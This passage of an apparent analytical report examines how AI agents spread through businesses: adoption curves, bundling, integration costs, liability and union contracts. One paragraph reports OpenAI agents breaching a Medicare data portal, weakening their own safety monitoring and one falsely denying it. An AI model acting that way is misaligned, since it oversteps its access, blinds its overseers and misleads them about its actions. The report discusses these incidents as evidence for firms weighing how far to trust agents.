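| Customer software (CRM) | 25.8% (2023) | 25% | 65% |
| Paid cloud services | 17.8% (2014), 45.3% (2023), 52.7% (2025) | 52% | 85% |
| AI of any kind | 13% (2024), 20% (2025) | 19% | 55% |

More than thirty years after R/3, most small firms in the EU had no planning software. Some will never need it, since a builder with 12 employees can manage with a spreadsheet. The figures also count each firm once, whatever its size. Large firms are about 3 percent of the total but employ a much larger share of workers, so the share of people working at a firm with planning software is higher than the 43 percent of firms that have it.

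Firms that rent software have mostly started with the kinds that are easiest to replace. According to EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*, 85 percent of the firms that paid for cloud services used them for email, 58 percent for accounting and only 28 percent for customer software. That is about 45 percent of all firms for email and 15 percent for customer software. New equipment can't explain the difference, since neither needs any, but customer software has to match how a particular firm sells, while email works much the same way everywhere.

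### How long an S-curve takes

The usual formula for the S-curve of adoption is the logistic curve:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of firms that have adopted the technology by year t, t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half, and k is the growth rate. In the early years, when almost nobody has the technology, the number of users grows by a fraction of roughly k per year. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

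ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)

The left-hand side is about −2.2 when s is 10 percent and +2.2 when s is 90 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/k years. The values of s at two dates are enough to estimate k.

For cloud computing, the left-hand side was −1.53 in 2014, when 17.8 percent of EU firms paid for it, and 0.11 in 2025, when 52.7 percent did. It rose by 1.64 in 11 years, so k is about 0.149 and adoption takes about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, from roughly 2009 to 2039. The curve also gives 45.3 percent for 2023, exactly what Eurostat found. This is only a weak check, because a straight line between 2014 and 2025 would also have come close, at 46.4 percent. If smaller firms follow the same curve as large ones, they are about 11 years behind.

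By the same calculation, AI is spreading three or four times as fast as the cloud did. Its rise from 13 to 20 percent in one year implies a k of about 0.51. At that rate it would take between 7 and 10 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, depending on how Eurostat rounded the two figures.

Planning software in Finland shows how a few early figures can mislead. Statistics Finland's *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) was used in 57 per cent of enterprises* reports that the 2023 share was up 20 percentage points in ten years and 46 points in fifteen, which puts it at 11 percent in 2008 and 37 percent in 2013. A logistic curve fitted to those two earlier figures would have predicted 93 percent for 2023, not 57. The statistics office has since changed how it defines a firm, which may account for some of the gap, but probably not for all 36 points. Another likely cause is that the firms with the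 most to gain had adopted first. The logistic formula assumes that every firm will eventually adopt and that the growth rate never changes, and neither was true of Finnish planning software.

Eurostat's AI figure also counts shallower use than its planning software figure does. A firm with a planning system has usually moved its central records into it, but a firm can count as using AI if one department uses it to summarize documents.

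### What took the time

Suppose a wholesaler with 200 employees wants to replace an old accounting program and a few dozen spreadsheets with planning software. A manager who finds a good product in March may have to wait for next year's budget. Lawyers on both sides then negotiate who pays if the system fails, where the vendor stores the data, and what happens to the price at renewal. The security staff ask who could see the wholesaler's records and how the vendor protects them.

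Then somebody has to move the data into the new program. The old program may list the same customer under three spellings, and one spreadsheet may count stock in boxes while another counts single items. A computer can copy these records in minutes, but an employee who knows the business has to decide which version is right. The staff also have to learn the new program, and for a few weeks they may run both systems and compare the results.

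The hardest part of adopting business software is often deciding whether the software or the firm should change. The supermarket chain Lidl gave up on a new SAP stock system in 2018, after seven years and a reported €500 million. German newspapers traced much of the trouble to how Lidl valued its stock. Lidl used the price it had paid, while the standard software used the retail price, so Lidl had the software altered.

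### Whether agents would take less time

Agents can do some of this work, such as finding the three spellings, proposing which to keep, writing the code that moves the records, and answering employees' questions about the new screens. But speeding up one step leaves the others as slow as before. If the wholesaler's project takes 18 months and moving data takes six of them, an agent that cuts those six months to one shortens the project only to 13 months.

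Firms could save more by keeping their old software and having agents use it through the screen, because they would not have to move any data. Vendors are also adapting their own programs for agents. According to Microsoft (2026), its Dynamics 365 business software now offers agents more than 650,000 actions in sales, finance, supply chains and other areas, under the same permissions and audit trails that apply to employees. A firm that already uses Dynamics would have less to connect and review.

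On the other hand, agents act, so their mistakes can do more harm. If planning software holds a wrong price, a salesperson may notice it before sending a quote, but an agent could send that quote to 400 customers overnight. So a security reviewer has to ask what an agent may change, spend or promise, as well as what it may read.

Agents can also be harder to budget for than software subscriptions, which have a fixed price per employee, or *seat*. Microsoft has begun charging for some agent work by use. From December 1, 2026, this billing is on by default for its small and midsize business Copilot licenses, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Resellers can set the limit to zero. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects office customers to accept usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have.

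Microsoft's plans suggest that connecting agents to a firm will still take a lot of human work. In July 2026 it said it would place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists inside customers' businesses, after a trial year of 330 projects at 164 customers. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that building a broad business in AI for companies was "a decadelong thing". He was explaining why Microsoft would not chase quick sales to a few AI startups, so he had a reason to emphasize the long term. A decade would still be about a third of the time the logistic curve implies for the cloud.

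### What bundling skips

*Bundling* means adding AI to software that customers already have, such as an office suite or operating system. In a firm that uses Microsoft 365, the employees already have accounts, Microsoft holds their email and files, and the lawyers and security staff have approved the vendor. An administrator can give everyone an AI assistant by changing a setting. Microsoft and phone makers can also deliver one to individuals in an ordinary Windows or phone update, so users don't have to choose to install it.

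How much bundling speeds up adoption depends on the price. In January 2025 Google included its Gemini AI in Workspace, its office suite for businesses. A firm on a popular plan had been paying $12 a month per employee for the suite and $20 more if it wanted Gemini. The new price was $14 for both. Managers no longer had to argue for buying Gemini, because every customer on the plan was paying for it.

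Microsoft left more of the buying decision to its customers. Subscribers to its business suite can use a basic Copilot chat at no extra charge, but the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a firm's own documents and messages, has a list price of $30 a month per user. The customer doesn't have to vet a new vendor but still has to budget for Copilot. Microsoft has been making that easier. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that many customers get 20 to 40 percent off, and that a $99 bundle called E7 combines Copilot with a tool for managing agents. E7 also includes security products, so a firm may buy it without much interest in the AI.

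Microsoft measures how long a customer takes to reach "high usage", when more than 80 percent of the users covered are active each month. In July it reported that this time had fallen from months to days within a year. If so, bundling and a better product have nearly eliminated the delay between switching Copilot on and having most people try it. But a person counts as active after asking Copilot one question in a month, and firms that buy early may be the most eager to use it.

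A bundle can also introduce agents to people who were only looking for a chatbot. In September 2026, Microsoft merged its consumer and business Copilot apps into one app with tabs for different modes (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). The modes include Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks, and Autopilot, which runs agents for long periods. An employee who opens the app to summarize an email can see the tabs for agents. Microsoft also picks the model automatically for 90 percent of Copilot requests, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-5.

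### Access, seats, users and delegation

Reports about the spread of AI at work often mix up four numbers: how many people have access to it, how many seats firms have paid for, how many people use it in a given week, and how many people hand it whole tasks. Only the last measures digital labor, and each of the others can be many times larger.

Microsoft's own figures for AI adoption differ by as much as a factor of sixty, though each is accurate by its own definition. In October 2025 the company counted 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, and 150 million monthly users of its various Copilots, including those for programmers and consumers. Three months later it disclosed for the first time how many Microsoft 365 Copilot seats firms had bought. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that the total was 15 million, compared with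 450 million paid seats for the suite itself.

These are the latest figures for Copilot in Microsoft's business suite:

| What is counted | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | Up to 470 million seats (October 2026) | Whether they have ever opened it |
| Paid Copilot seats | More than 30 million (July 2026) | Whether the employee uses the seat |
| Weekly users | No total. Daily users rose nearly 50% in the quarter to September | How many there were to begin with |
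| People who delegate whole tasks | No total. "Automated tasks" nearly doubled between July and October | How many people, and how large the tasks were |

The 470 million is the number of paid seats for the whole suite, from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). It is an upper limit on access to Copilot, since an administrator can turn Copilot off. The growth rates are from Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Millward notes that the company gave no new user numbers that quarter. Companies can choose which figures to publish, and a growth rate given without the starting figure can make a small number look impressive.

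Some of Microsoft's other figures are hard to interpret as evidence of delegation. Its management tool had more than 50 million agents registered in October, up over 30 percent in a quarter. A registered agent might process invoices all day, or an employee might have built it and never used it again. The number of customers paying for Copilot by use grew by more than 75 percent in the same quarter. This is better evidence that firms are giving agents work, because these customers pay only for what the agents do. In July, when Microsoft had just begun billing for Cowork this way, it put the number of these customers in the thousands.

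Paid seats are the only one of these series with enough dated figures to fit a curve. There were 15 million in January 2026, 20 million in April and 30 million in July. If every Microsoft 365 seat will eventually have Copilot, the rise from January to July implies a k of about 1.5, and going from 10 to 90 percent would take only three years. But a logistic curve fits just as well if firms will only ever want 100 million Copilot seats. Both curves give 21 or 22 million seats for April, close to the real figure, but the first levels off at more than four times as many seats as the second. Early sales show that paid Copilot is spreading much faster than cloud computing did, but they aren't enough to predict how many seats firms will eventually buy.

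Google's best-known figure is for its Gemini app, which passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land's "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says" (October 2026). That figure is a poor measure of demand for AI at work because it counts everyone who opens the app at least once a month for any purpose, including homework and recipes. Paid Workspace seats would be no better, because the price now includes Gemini whether or not anyone wants it.

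The time people spend using AI would be more informative than any of these totals. Microsoft reported in July that conversations per Copilot user had nearly doubled in a year and that weekly engagement matched that of Outlook, its email program. Yet in Bick and colleagues' surveys, average hours among American workers who used AI stayed flat. These findings can both be true, because Microsoft's figure covers only its own product, which it had just improved, and some of its users may have switched from ChatGPT. New users also tend to be less keen than early ones, which would hold down the average in a survey of all workers.

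### What changes when the employer pays

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), published in April, compares people who use AI through their employer with those who pay for it themselves. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults in early March, drawn from a panel that represents the whole population. Half had used AI in the past week. Among those with jobs, the share who used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks depended strongly on who was paying:

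| Type of access | Used AI at least as much for work |
|---|---|
| Free version | 38% |
| Own paid subscription | 58% |
| Subscription paid by the employer | 76% |

Copilot was the most common paid service, which Epoch attributes to bundling with Microsoft 365. Employees may use AI for work because their employer bought them a subscription, but Epoch points out that employees who hit the limits of a free version may also ask their employer for a better one. The survey question compares work use with personal use and doesn't measure the amount of either. Someone who asks an office Copilot one question a week and never uses AI at home would count toward the 76 percent. Many employers discourage personal use of work accounts, which would raise that figure even if people did very little with them.

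About half of those who used AI for work did so through a free version or their own subscription. Like bundling, this lets employees start using AI without the firm having to buy or install it separately, and they don't need to ask anyone. But connecting a personal agent to the firm's files and accounts without permission may break company rules. Personal subscriptions therefore spread chatbots more easily than they spread digital labor, so employers will probably matter more for agents than they did for chatbots.

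In Epoch's survey, only 8 percent of respondents reported using agents, and more than 60 percent used AI for just one or two quick tasks even on their busiest days. Among those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27 percent said it had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21 percent said they had started doing new ones because of it. A replaced task can be as small as reading a summary instead of a document, so these answers don't mean that AI had taken over whole jobs.

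The survey came three months before Microsoft made Cowork available to all its business customers, so the 8 percent is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of bundling. If bundling mainly increases access, a repeat of the survey would find many more people with an agent in their office software but only slightly more using one. A large rise in use within a year would suggest that having to find, buy and install agents had been holding people back.

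### Teams and the competition cases

Microsoft Teams, a messaging and meeting program, shows how widely bundling can spread a product. Microsoft began including it in its business suites in 2017 at no extra charge, and by October 2023 it had 320 million monthly users, far more than its older rival Slack. A firm that already had Teams needed a good reason to pay for Slack as well. The pandemic also contributed to Teams' growth by making firms want video calls, and Zoom grew enormously without being bundled with an office suite.

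In July 2020, Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission opened a formal investigation three years later, and in June 2024 it told Microsoft its preliminary view was that tying Teams to the suites had broken the law since at least April 2019. In September 2025 it closed the case without a fine by making Microsoft's promises legally binding. Microsoft has to sell versions of its suites without Teams at a lower price, make it easier for rival programs to work with its own, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere. Most of the promises last seven years, but those on working with rivals and moving data last ten.

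The remedy came more than five years after the complaint, long after most customers had chosen a product. If AI agents spread as quickly as Copilot seats did in early 2026, a case that took as long would end after the market had settled.

Authorities have acted sooner on some AI bundles. In September 2025 US judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, as part of the remedy in its search monopoly case. Google can still pay phone makers to install Gemini, as long as they remain free to install rival apps. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for building its AI assistant into WhatsApp. That December it ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept competing chatbots off the service, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

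When Microsoft added Copilot to its suites for individuals and families, it raised the price of the personal plan in Australia by 45 percent. The country's competition and consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by not telling them they could keep the old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds. Subscribers who paid for Copilot only because they didn't know about the old plan would have counted as paying AI customers.

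At most, these actions oblige a company to offer a version of its software without the AI or to leave room for rivals. They don't stop it from putting AI into its own software, so they are unlikely to slow the spread of agents much. They could even speed it up if a bundled agent is mediocre, because a firm that gets a passable agent with its office suite may not look for a better one, just as many firms with Teams never tried Slack. For a competing agent, the price of the suite matters less than access to the email, files and calendars inside it, where the customer's work is. The Teams promises about working with rival programs cover messaging and meetings, so they don't guarantee an outside agent that access.

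## What companies have met when putting agents to work

Bundling can give nearly every office worker access to an agent, but employers still have to find work for it and decide how far to trust the results. Surveys show that AI already does some tasks that people used to give one another, though most firms can't yet see an effect on their profits.

### How many firms use AI

The best figures on firms come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of all US employers outside farming every two weeks. Only about a tenth of firms respond. The question covers any use of AI in the previous two weeks, so even very light use counts, as in Eurostat's survey.

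Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's survey results, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. That implies a logistic growth rate k of about 0.50, almost the same as in the EU. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about nine years. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so later results, including the 25 percent from the survey to November 1, may not be comparable.

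Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50.

Most of this use was narrow, at least last winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more detailed answers from about 117,000 firms. Of those using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their existing tasks, and about 2 percent reported cutting jobs.

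Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In the Census data, 32 percent of workers are at firms that use AI. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey put the share at 78 percent, according to TechInformed. The Federal Reserve attributes such gaps partly to how the questions are worded and how much respondents know about their firms. Some respondents may also give the answer that makes their firm look modern.

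### What workers hand over

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring digital labor. In July, Epoch and Ipsos asked a representative sample of 1,106 employed adults about ten common kinds of office work. Twenty percent said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analyzing data, at 7.1 percent, followed by reading work documents and maintaining records.

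A person needs to report only one task to be counted in the 20 percent, and two members of a team may have reported the same one. Some of them probably gave the task to a chatbot rather than an agent, since only 8 percent of adults in Epoch's March survey reported using agents. But the figure includes a change that counts of job cuts leave out. If a manager used to pay a contractor to summarize sales data and now asks an AI, nobody at the firm loses a job, but the contractor gets fewer orders.

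Workers kept 66 percent of the AI's results with minor or no edits. They saved time on 37 percent of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53 percent when it did most or all of it. The difference may arise because people hand over the tasks AI does best. About one task in six took longer than before.

The hours saved are still modest. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 55 percent of workers in March 2026 had used AI on the job, but 30 percent of those had not used it in the past week. Among those who had, 56 percent saved two hours or less and 15 percent saved more than four. If that last group saved six hours on average, weekly users saved about two hours each. The average across all workers was then roughly three-quarters of an hour, or 2 percent of a full-time week.

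### What firms get back

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by university and central bank researchers, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The paper first appeared in February, so it can't reflect the stronger agents released since.

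The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of large organizations expanding their use of agents beyond pilots rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year. The share stayed at 22 percent among organizations with less than $1 billion in revenue. The share of all respondents who saw any effect of AI on profits also stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has little reason to play down the benefits.

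A November survey by Genpact is the weakest of these sources, because Genpact sells the kind of help it concludes companies need. Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reports that 79 percent of 2,005 executives said their companies had agents in production. Only 20 percent described broad use, and the study's lead author told Newsweek that some respondents may have counted chatbots. On average, the executives said that 49 percent of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. Nobody checked these estimates against the companies' accounts, and a project with modest goals could meet expectations with small gains. Still, the other two surveys also found that many companies had not seen benefits for the firm as a whole.

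One reason is that small time savings are hard to turn into money. If ten employees each save two hours a week, the firm has freed up the hours of half a full-time job, but they are spread across ten people it still pays in full. In Genpact's survey, 46 percent of executives named difficulty using the freed time as an obstacle, making it the most common one.

### The costs of fitting an agent in

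Firms also have to weigh what they spend to make an agent useful. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of this, drawing on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of the developers of 86 agents in use or in trials. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and the study finished in November 2025, so the results describe early, fairly successful projects.

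Suppose an online retailer with 300 employees wants an agent to handle returns. Its integration cost has six main parts:

- **Cleaning data.** The sales program and the warehouse program number orders differently, so the agent can't tell whether a returned coat has arrived. Somebody has to match the records and keep them matched. In five of the 20 interviews, old systems and the security rules around them limited what the agent could do.
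- **Granting permissions.** The agent needs to see customers' addresses and issue refunds, perhaps up to $100. Some teams gave agents the same access as the employee using them, and others let agents read records but not change them.
- **Writing down unwritten rules.** Experienced staff accept late returns from loyal customers, although the policy forbids it. Written rules can also backfire. CFO Brew (2026) describes a Salesforce agent that had picked up unwanted material from help pages about moving from another company's product. The team banned any talk of competitors, which caused new trouble when customers had legitimate questions.
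- **Testing.** The retailer needs a set of past returns with the right decision for each. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no such set and relied on users' feedback and comparisons between versions. Others spent months collecting and labeling examples. A new model can also break an agent that worked well.
- **Supervision.** Someone has to approve large refunds and look at unusual cases. In the survey, 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.
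- **Redesigning the process.** An agent can answer a customer in seconds, but if the warehouse takes five days to inspect the coat, the refund still takes five days. To speed it up, the retailer might refund cheap items without inspecting them, which means the warehouse and finance departments have to agree to a new rule.

Better models have probably reduced some of these costs since 2025. An agent can now match many of the records itself, and one that works reliably for hours doesn't need a person every ten steps. Redesigning work depends much less on the model. McKinsey's "high performers" are the 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of profits and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This doesn't prove that redesign raises profits, since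 well-run firms may be better at both.

Firms that solve one problem can also run into another. In a survey described in Futurum Group's *Agentic AI’s Real Test Is Process Redesign*, firms that considered themselves behind their competitors struggled most with old systems and with getting staff to adapt. Firms that considered themselves ahead were more likely to worry about whether agents were reliable (58.5 percent versus 50.5 percent).

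### The last mile, then and now

Economists have measured how much such costs can slow the adoption of computer vision, an earlier kind of AI that recognizes things in images. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarizes their study. They identified 414 work tasks that involve looking at something, asked people who do them how accurate a machine would have to be, and compared the cost of customizing a system with the wages it would save. AI could technically do 80 percent of the tasks, but after the cost of customization, which they call the last mile, it was worth automating only 23 percent of the work, measured by wages.

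In the researchers' example, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 each, and they spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A vision system could therefore save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A factory with hundreds of bakers might find it worthwhile. Most firms were too small to justify such a system, and even one with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But the researchers estimated that if vendors sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share worth automating could reach 88 percent.

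A general-purpose model is a shared system of this kind. In 14 of Pan and colleagues' 20 cases, the team gave instructions to an existing model without training it further. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast starts from the same 23 percent, which may be too low if general-purpose models have removed much of the cost of customization.

The effect is easiest to see in a break-even formula. Let F be the set-up cost, w the cost of having a person handle one return, and c the cost of having an agent do it, including checks. The agent pays for itself after n returns, where

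n = F / (w − c)

Suppose a person costs $5 per return and an agent costs $2.

| Firm and method | Set-up cost | Returns needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer that trains its own model | $600,000 | 200,000 |
| Retailer that uses a general model | $60,000 | 20,000 |
| Two-person online shop that uses a general model | $500 | 167 |

With 50,000 returns a year, the retailer would need four years to recover the cost of its own model, but only about five months to recover the cost of a general one.

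A general model does less to reduce c. The vision study assumed a machine as accurate as the worker, so it included no cost for supervising a less reliable one. If checks raise the agent's cost to $4.50 per return, the retailer using a general model needs 120,000 returns to break even, and above $5 per return it cannot break even at any volume. A firm can spread an agent's setup cost over more work, but the total cost of checking rises with the number of results.

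### Large companies and a very small one

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan chose where to use agents much as the vision study would suggest. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that managers looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents handle well. They chose sales invoices, which are complicated because the price of each load depends on the by-products in it. In six months, agents processed invoices worth about $500 million for one product line. The company reported significant savings and plans to expand to other products.

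Salesforce, which sells business software and agents, started with hundreds of agents for its own use, then cut back to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents before its chief information officer decided the count was of little use and focused on whole processes instead. Fortune chose these companies because they ranked highly for their use of agents, so typical firms have probably had more trouble. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* reports that some companies have rehired people where agents failed, as the payments company Klarna did in customer service.

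A two-person online shop avoids much of this. The owners know every rule, have every password and can change how they handle returns in an afternoon. The $500 in the table is 20 hours of their time at $25 an hour, and they would recover that amount in about four months at ten returns a week. If integration costs were the main obstacle to adopting AI, such firms should be far ahead of slightly larger ones in adopting it.

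The smallest firms are only slightly ahead in using AI. In Willison's averages, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used it, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Many very small firms are builders or hairdressers with little computer work, so a fairer test would compare online shops of different sizes. The shop also has less to gain. Its agent would save about $1,560 a year of the owners' own time, and one of them would still have to check the refunds. Small firms avoid much of the work of coordinating people, but they need a reliable agent as much as larger firms do.

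### Who answers for a mistake

An agent can't pay compensation, so customers will seek it from the firm that uses the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly said that travelers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but a firm would be unwise to expect a better result for an agent that issues refunds. Whether the firm can recover the money from the agent's vendor depends largely on their contract.

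A firm can make one of its employees responsible for an agent's decisions, but someone who approves 300 refunds a day with a click is responsible mainly in name. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work, and need to supervise agents while they are running. That costs more, which reduces the savings from using agents. Few firms had settled these questions by late 2025. MIT Sloan's *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues* (2026) reports that fewer than a fifth of 132 surveyed enterprises had redesigned workflows, clarified who was accountable and rethought people's roles.

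OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 gave firms more reason to be careful. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). OpenAI later described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026).

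Nineteen cases are little evidence of how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI's agents do an enormous number of tasks. A company that publishes its incidents may also look worse than one that doesn't. The details of the cases are more troubling than their number, because a firm that supervises its agents through logs and automatic monitors needs to know that an agent won't interfere with them. It also needs its vendor to report a breach within days.

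It is hard to tell how much these cases reduced confidence in AI. Confidence was already low, since USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that only 14 percent of adults trusted information from AI in June 2025. The Census Bureau's share of firms using AI kept rising through the autumn, but a firm that kept its chatbots and refused to let an agent issue refunds would still count as using AI. Lost confidence would be more likely to appear in what firms allow agents to do without asking.

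## Worker resistance, union bargaining and customers who prefer people

A firm that trusts an agent still needs other people to cooperate. Employees know things the agent has to learn, unions may have negotiated limits on AI, and customers can ask for a person or take their business elsewhere. All three groups can slow the spread of agents, but they affect very different amounts of remote-capable work.

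### What employees can hold back

At the online retailer with 300 employees, experienced staff accept late returns from loyal customers although the policy forbids it. If a manager asks them to help set up a returns agent, they have little reason to mention these exceptions. If they don't, the agent would turn loyal customers away, and the manager might end the trial. Employees can also keep doing the work by hand, give the agent vague instructions or approve its results without reading them. A manager would find it hard to tell any of this from ordinary trouble with a new tool.

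Workers can withhold knowledge in this way wherever an agent depends on existing staff, which includes most remote-capable work at established firms. But this works only if the agent can't infer the knowledge from records. An agent that could read two years of returns might work out which customers get special treatment without being told.

Many workers have a motive to resist AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. So far, though, job postings and layoffs in more exposed occupations have shown no statistically significant response to AI. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that workers who don't use AI are 18 percentage points more likely to see it as a threat to their career. This may be because fear keeps people from using AI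 or because using it reassures them.

In an April 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44 percent of Generation Z workers, according to Allwork.Space's *New Research Suggests Smaller Paychecks Are Fueling the AI Backlash* (2026). The survey's definition of sabotage included acts that would slow the adoption of agents, such as refusing to use a required tool or deliberately producing poor work, but also putting company information into public AI tools and using unapproved AI systems. People who do the latter may be keener on AI than their managers are, so the share who resist it is probably lower than 29 percent. The survey doesn't show whether any of this delayed a project, and field evidence on that question is scarce.

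Employers can also pay for cooperation. Suppose teaching an agent raises an employee's chance of losing her $60,000-a-year job by 10 percentage points, and losing it would cost her six months' pay. Her expected loss is $3,000, which a bonus or a believable promise of another job could cover. A firm that plans to save her whole salary can easily afford to compensate her.

### What union contracts say about AI

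Union contracts are harder to get around than informal resistance, but they cover few office workers in the US. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 5.9 percent of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. The share was roughly 9 percent in office and administrative jobs, which include many government clerks, and a few percent in computing and finance. Unions matter more in parts of Europe. Collective agreements cover nearly all employees in France and Austria, and German works councils, which employees elect, have a legal say over software that can monitor staff.

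Contracts can require an employer to give notice before using AI, get consent, or pay people as if AI had not done the work. A few ban some uses. The table compares the main American examples. The writers' terms come from the Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the actors' from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), and the dockworkers' from their contract with USMX, an alliance of port employers on the East and Gulf Coasts.

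| Contract | Notice | Consent | Pay | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Studios must tell writers which material came from AI | Studios can't require writers to use AI | An AI draft doesn't reduce the writer's fee | None |
| Writers, 2026–2030 | Studios must also tell the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Actors, 2023 | Studios must notify the union and bargain before using an AI-generated performer | Required for many uses of an actor's digital replica, but not for dubbing | Negotiable when the studio didn't make the replica | None |
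| Actors, 2026–2030 | Stricter schedule for notice and bargaining | Also required for dubbing, from July 2027 | At least the daily minimum for such replicas | Most use of replicas during a strike |
| Dockworkers, 2024–2030 | A joint committee reviews new technology | Employers must agree staffing with the union or complete a set procedure | No AI terms | Fully automated terminals, and AI for clerical work |

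The writers' contract lets a studio generate a script with AI. But if the studio then hires a writer to fix it, it has to pay that person as the first writer, not at the lower rate for a rewrite. This rule removes much of the saving and doesn't require anyone to judge how good the AI is.

The actors' union wanted something similar for synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that aren't copies of a real actor. Studios would have paid a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused and the two sides settled on a vaguer rule. A studio has to show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, but the contract doesn't define the phrase. The union's chief negotiator expects each case to take about a month of bargaining and arbitration.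 If a studio has already booked stages and crew for a film, that delay could cost it more than hiring an actor.

The dockworkers' contract forbids employers to use automation or AI for clerical functions, even though TheWrap considers an outright ban impossible for any union to negotiate. The contract is best known for protecting work with cranes and containers, but the port clerks' work includes preparing time sheets, calculating storage days and planning where containers go on a ship, and much of it takes place on a computer. A terminal operator that breaks the rules on new technology must pay $10,000 a day. The contract covers only about 24,000 people, though, and most of their work is physical.

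Dockworkers have unusual bargaining power because cargo has to pass through a port. Their three-day strike in October 2024 threatened trade along half the country's coastline. Office workers can't cause as much disruption if their employer can send the work elsewhere, and agents could do some of it during a strike. The actors' ban on using most digital replicas during a strike addresses the same problem.

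Strong unions don't always use their power to stop automation. The West Coast dockworkers' contract allows "no interference by the Union" with employers' right to adopt labor-saving methods, according to the *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) from PMA, which represents the employers. Fortune (2024) reports that the union won large pay rises while driverless vehicles eliminated hundreds of jobs at California ports. Union members may accept a technology they would otherwise fight if they share in the savings.

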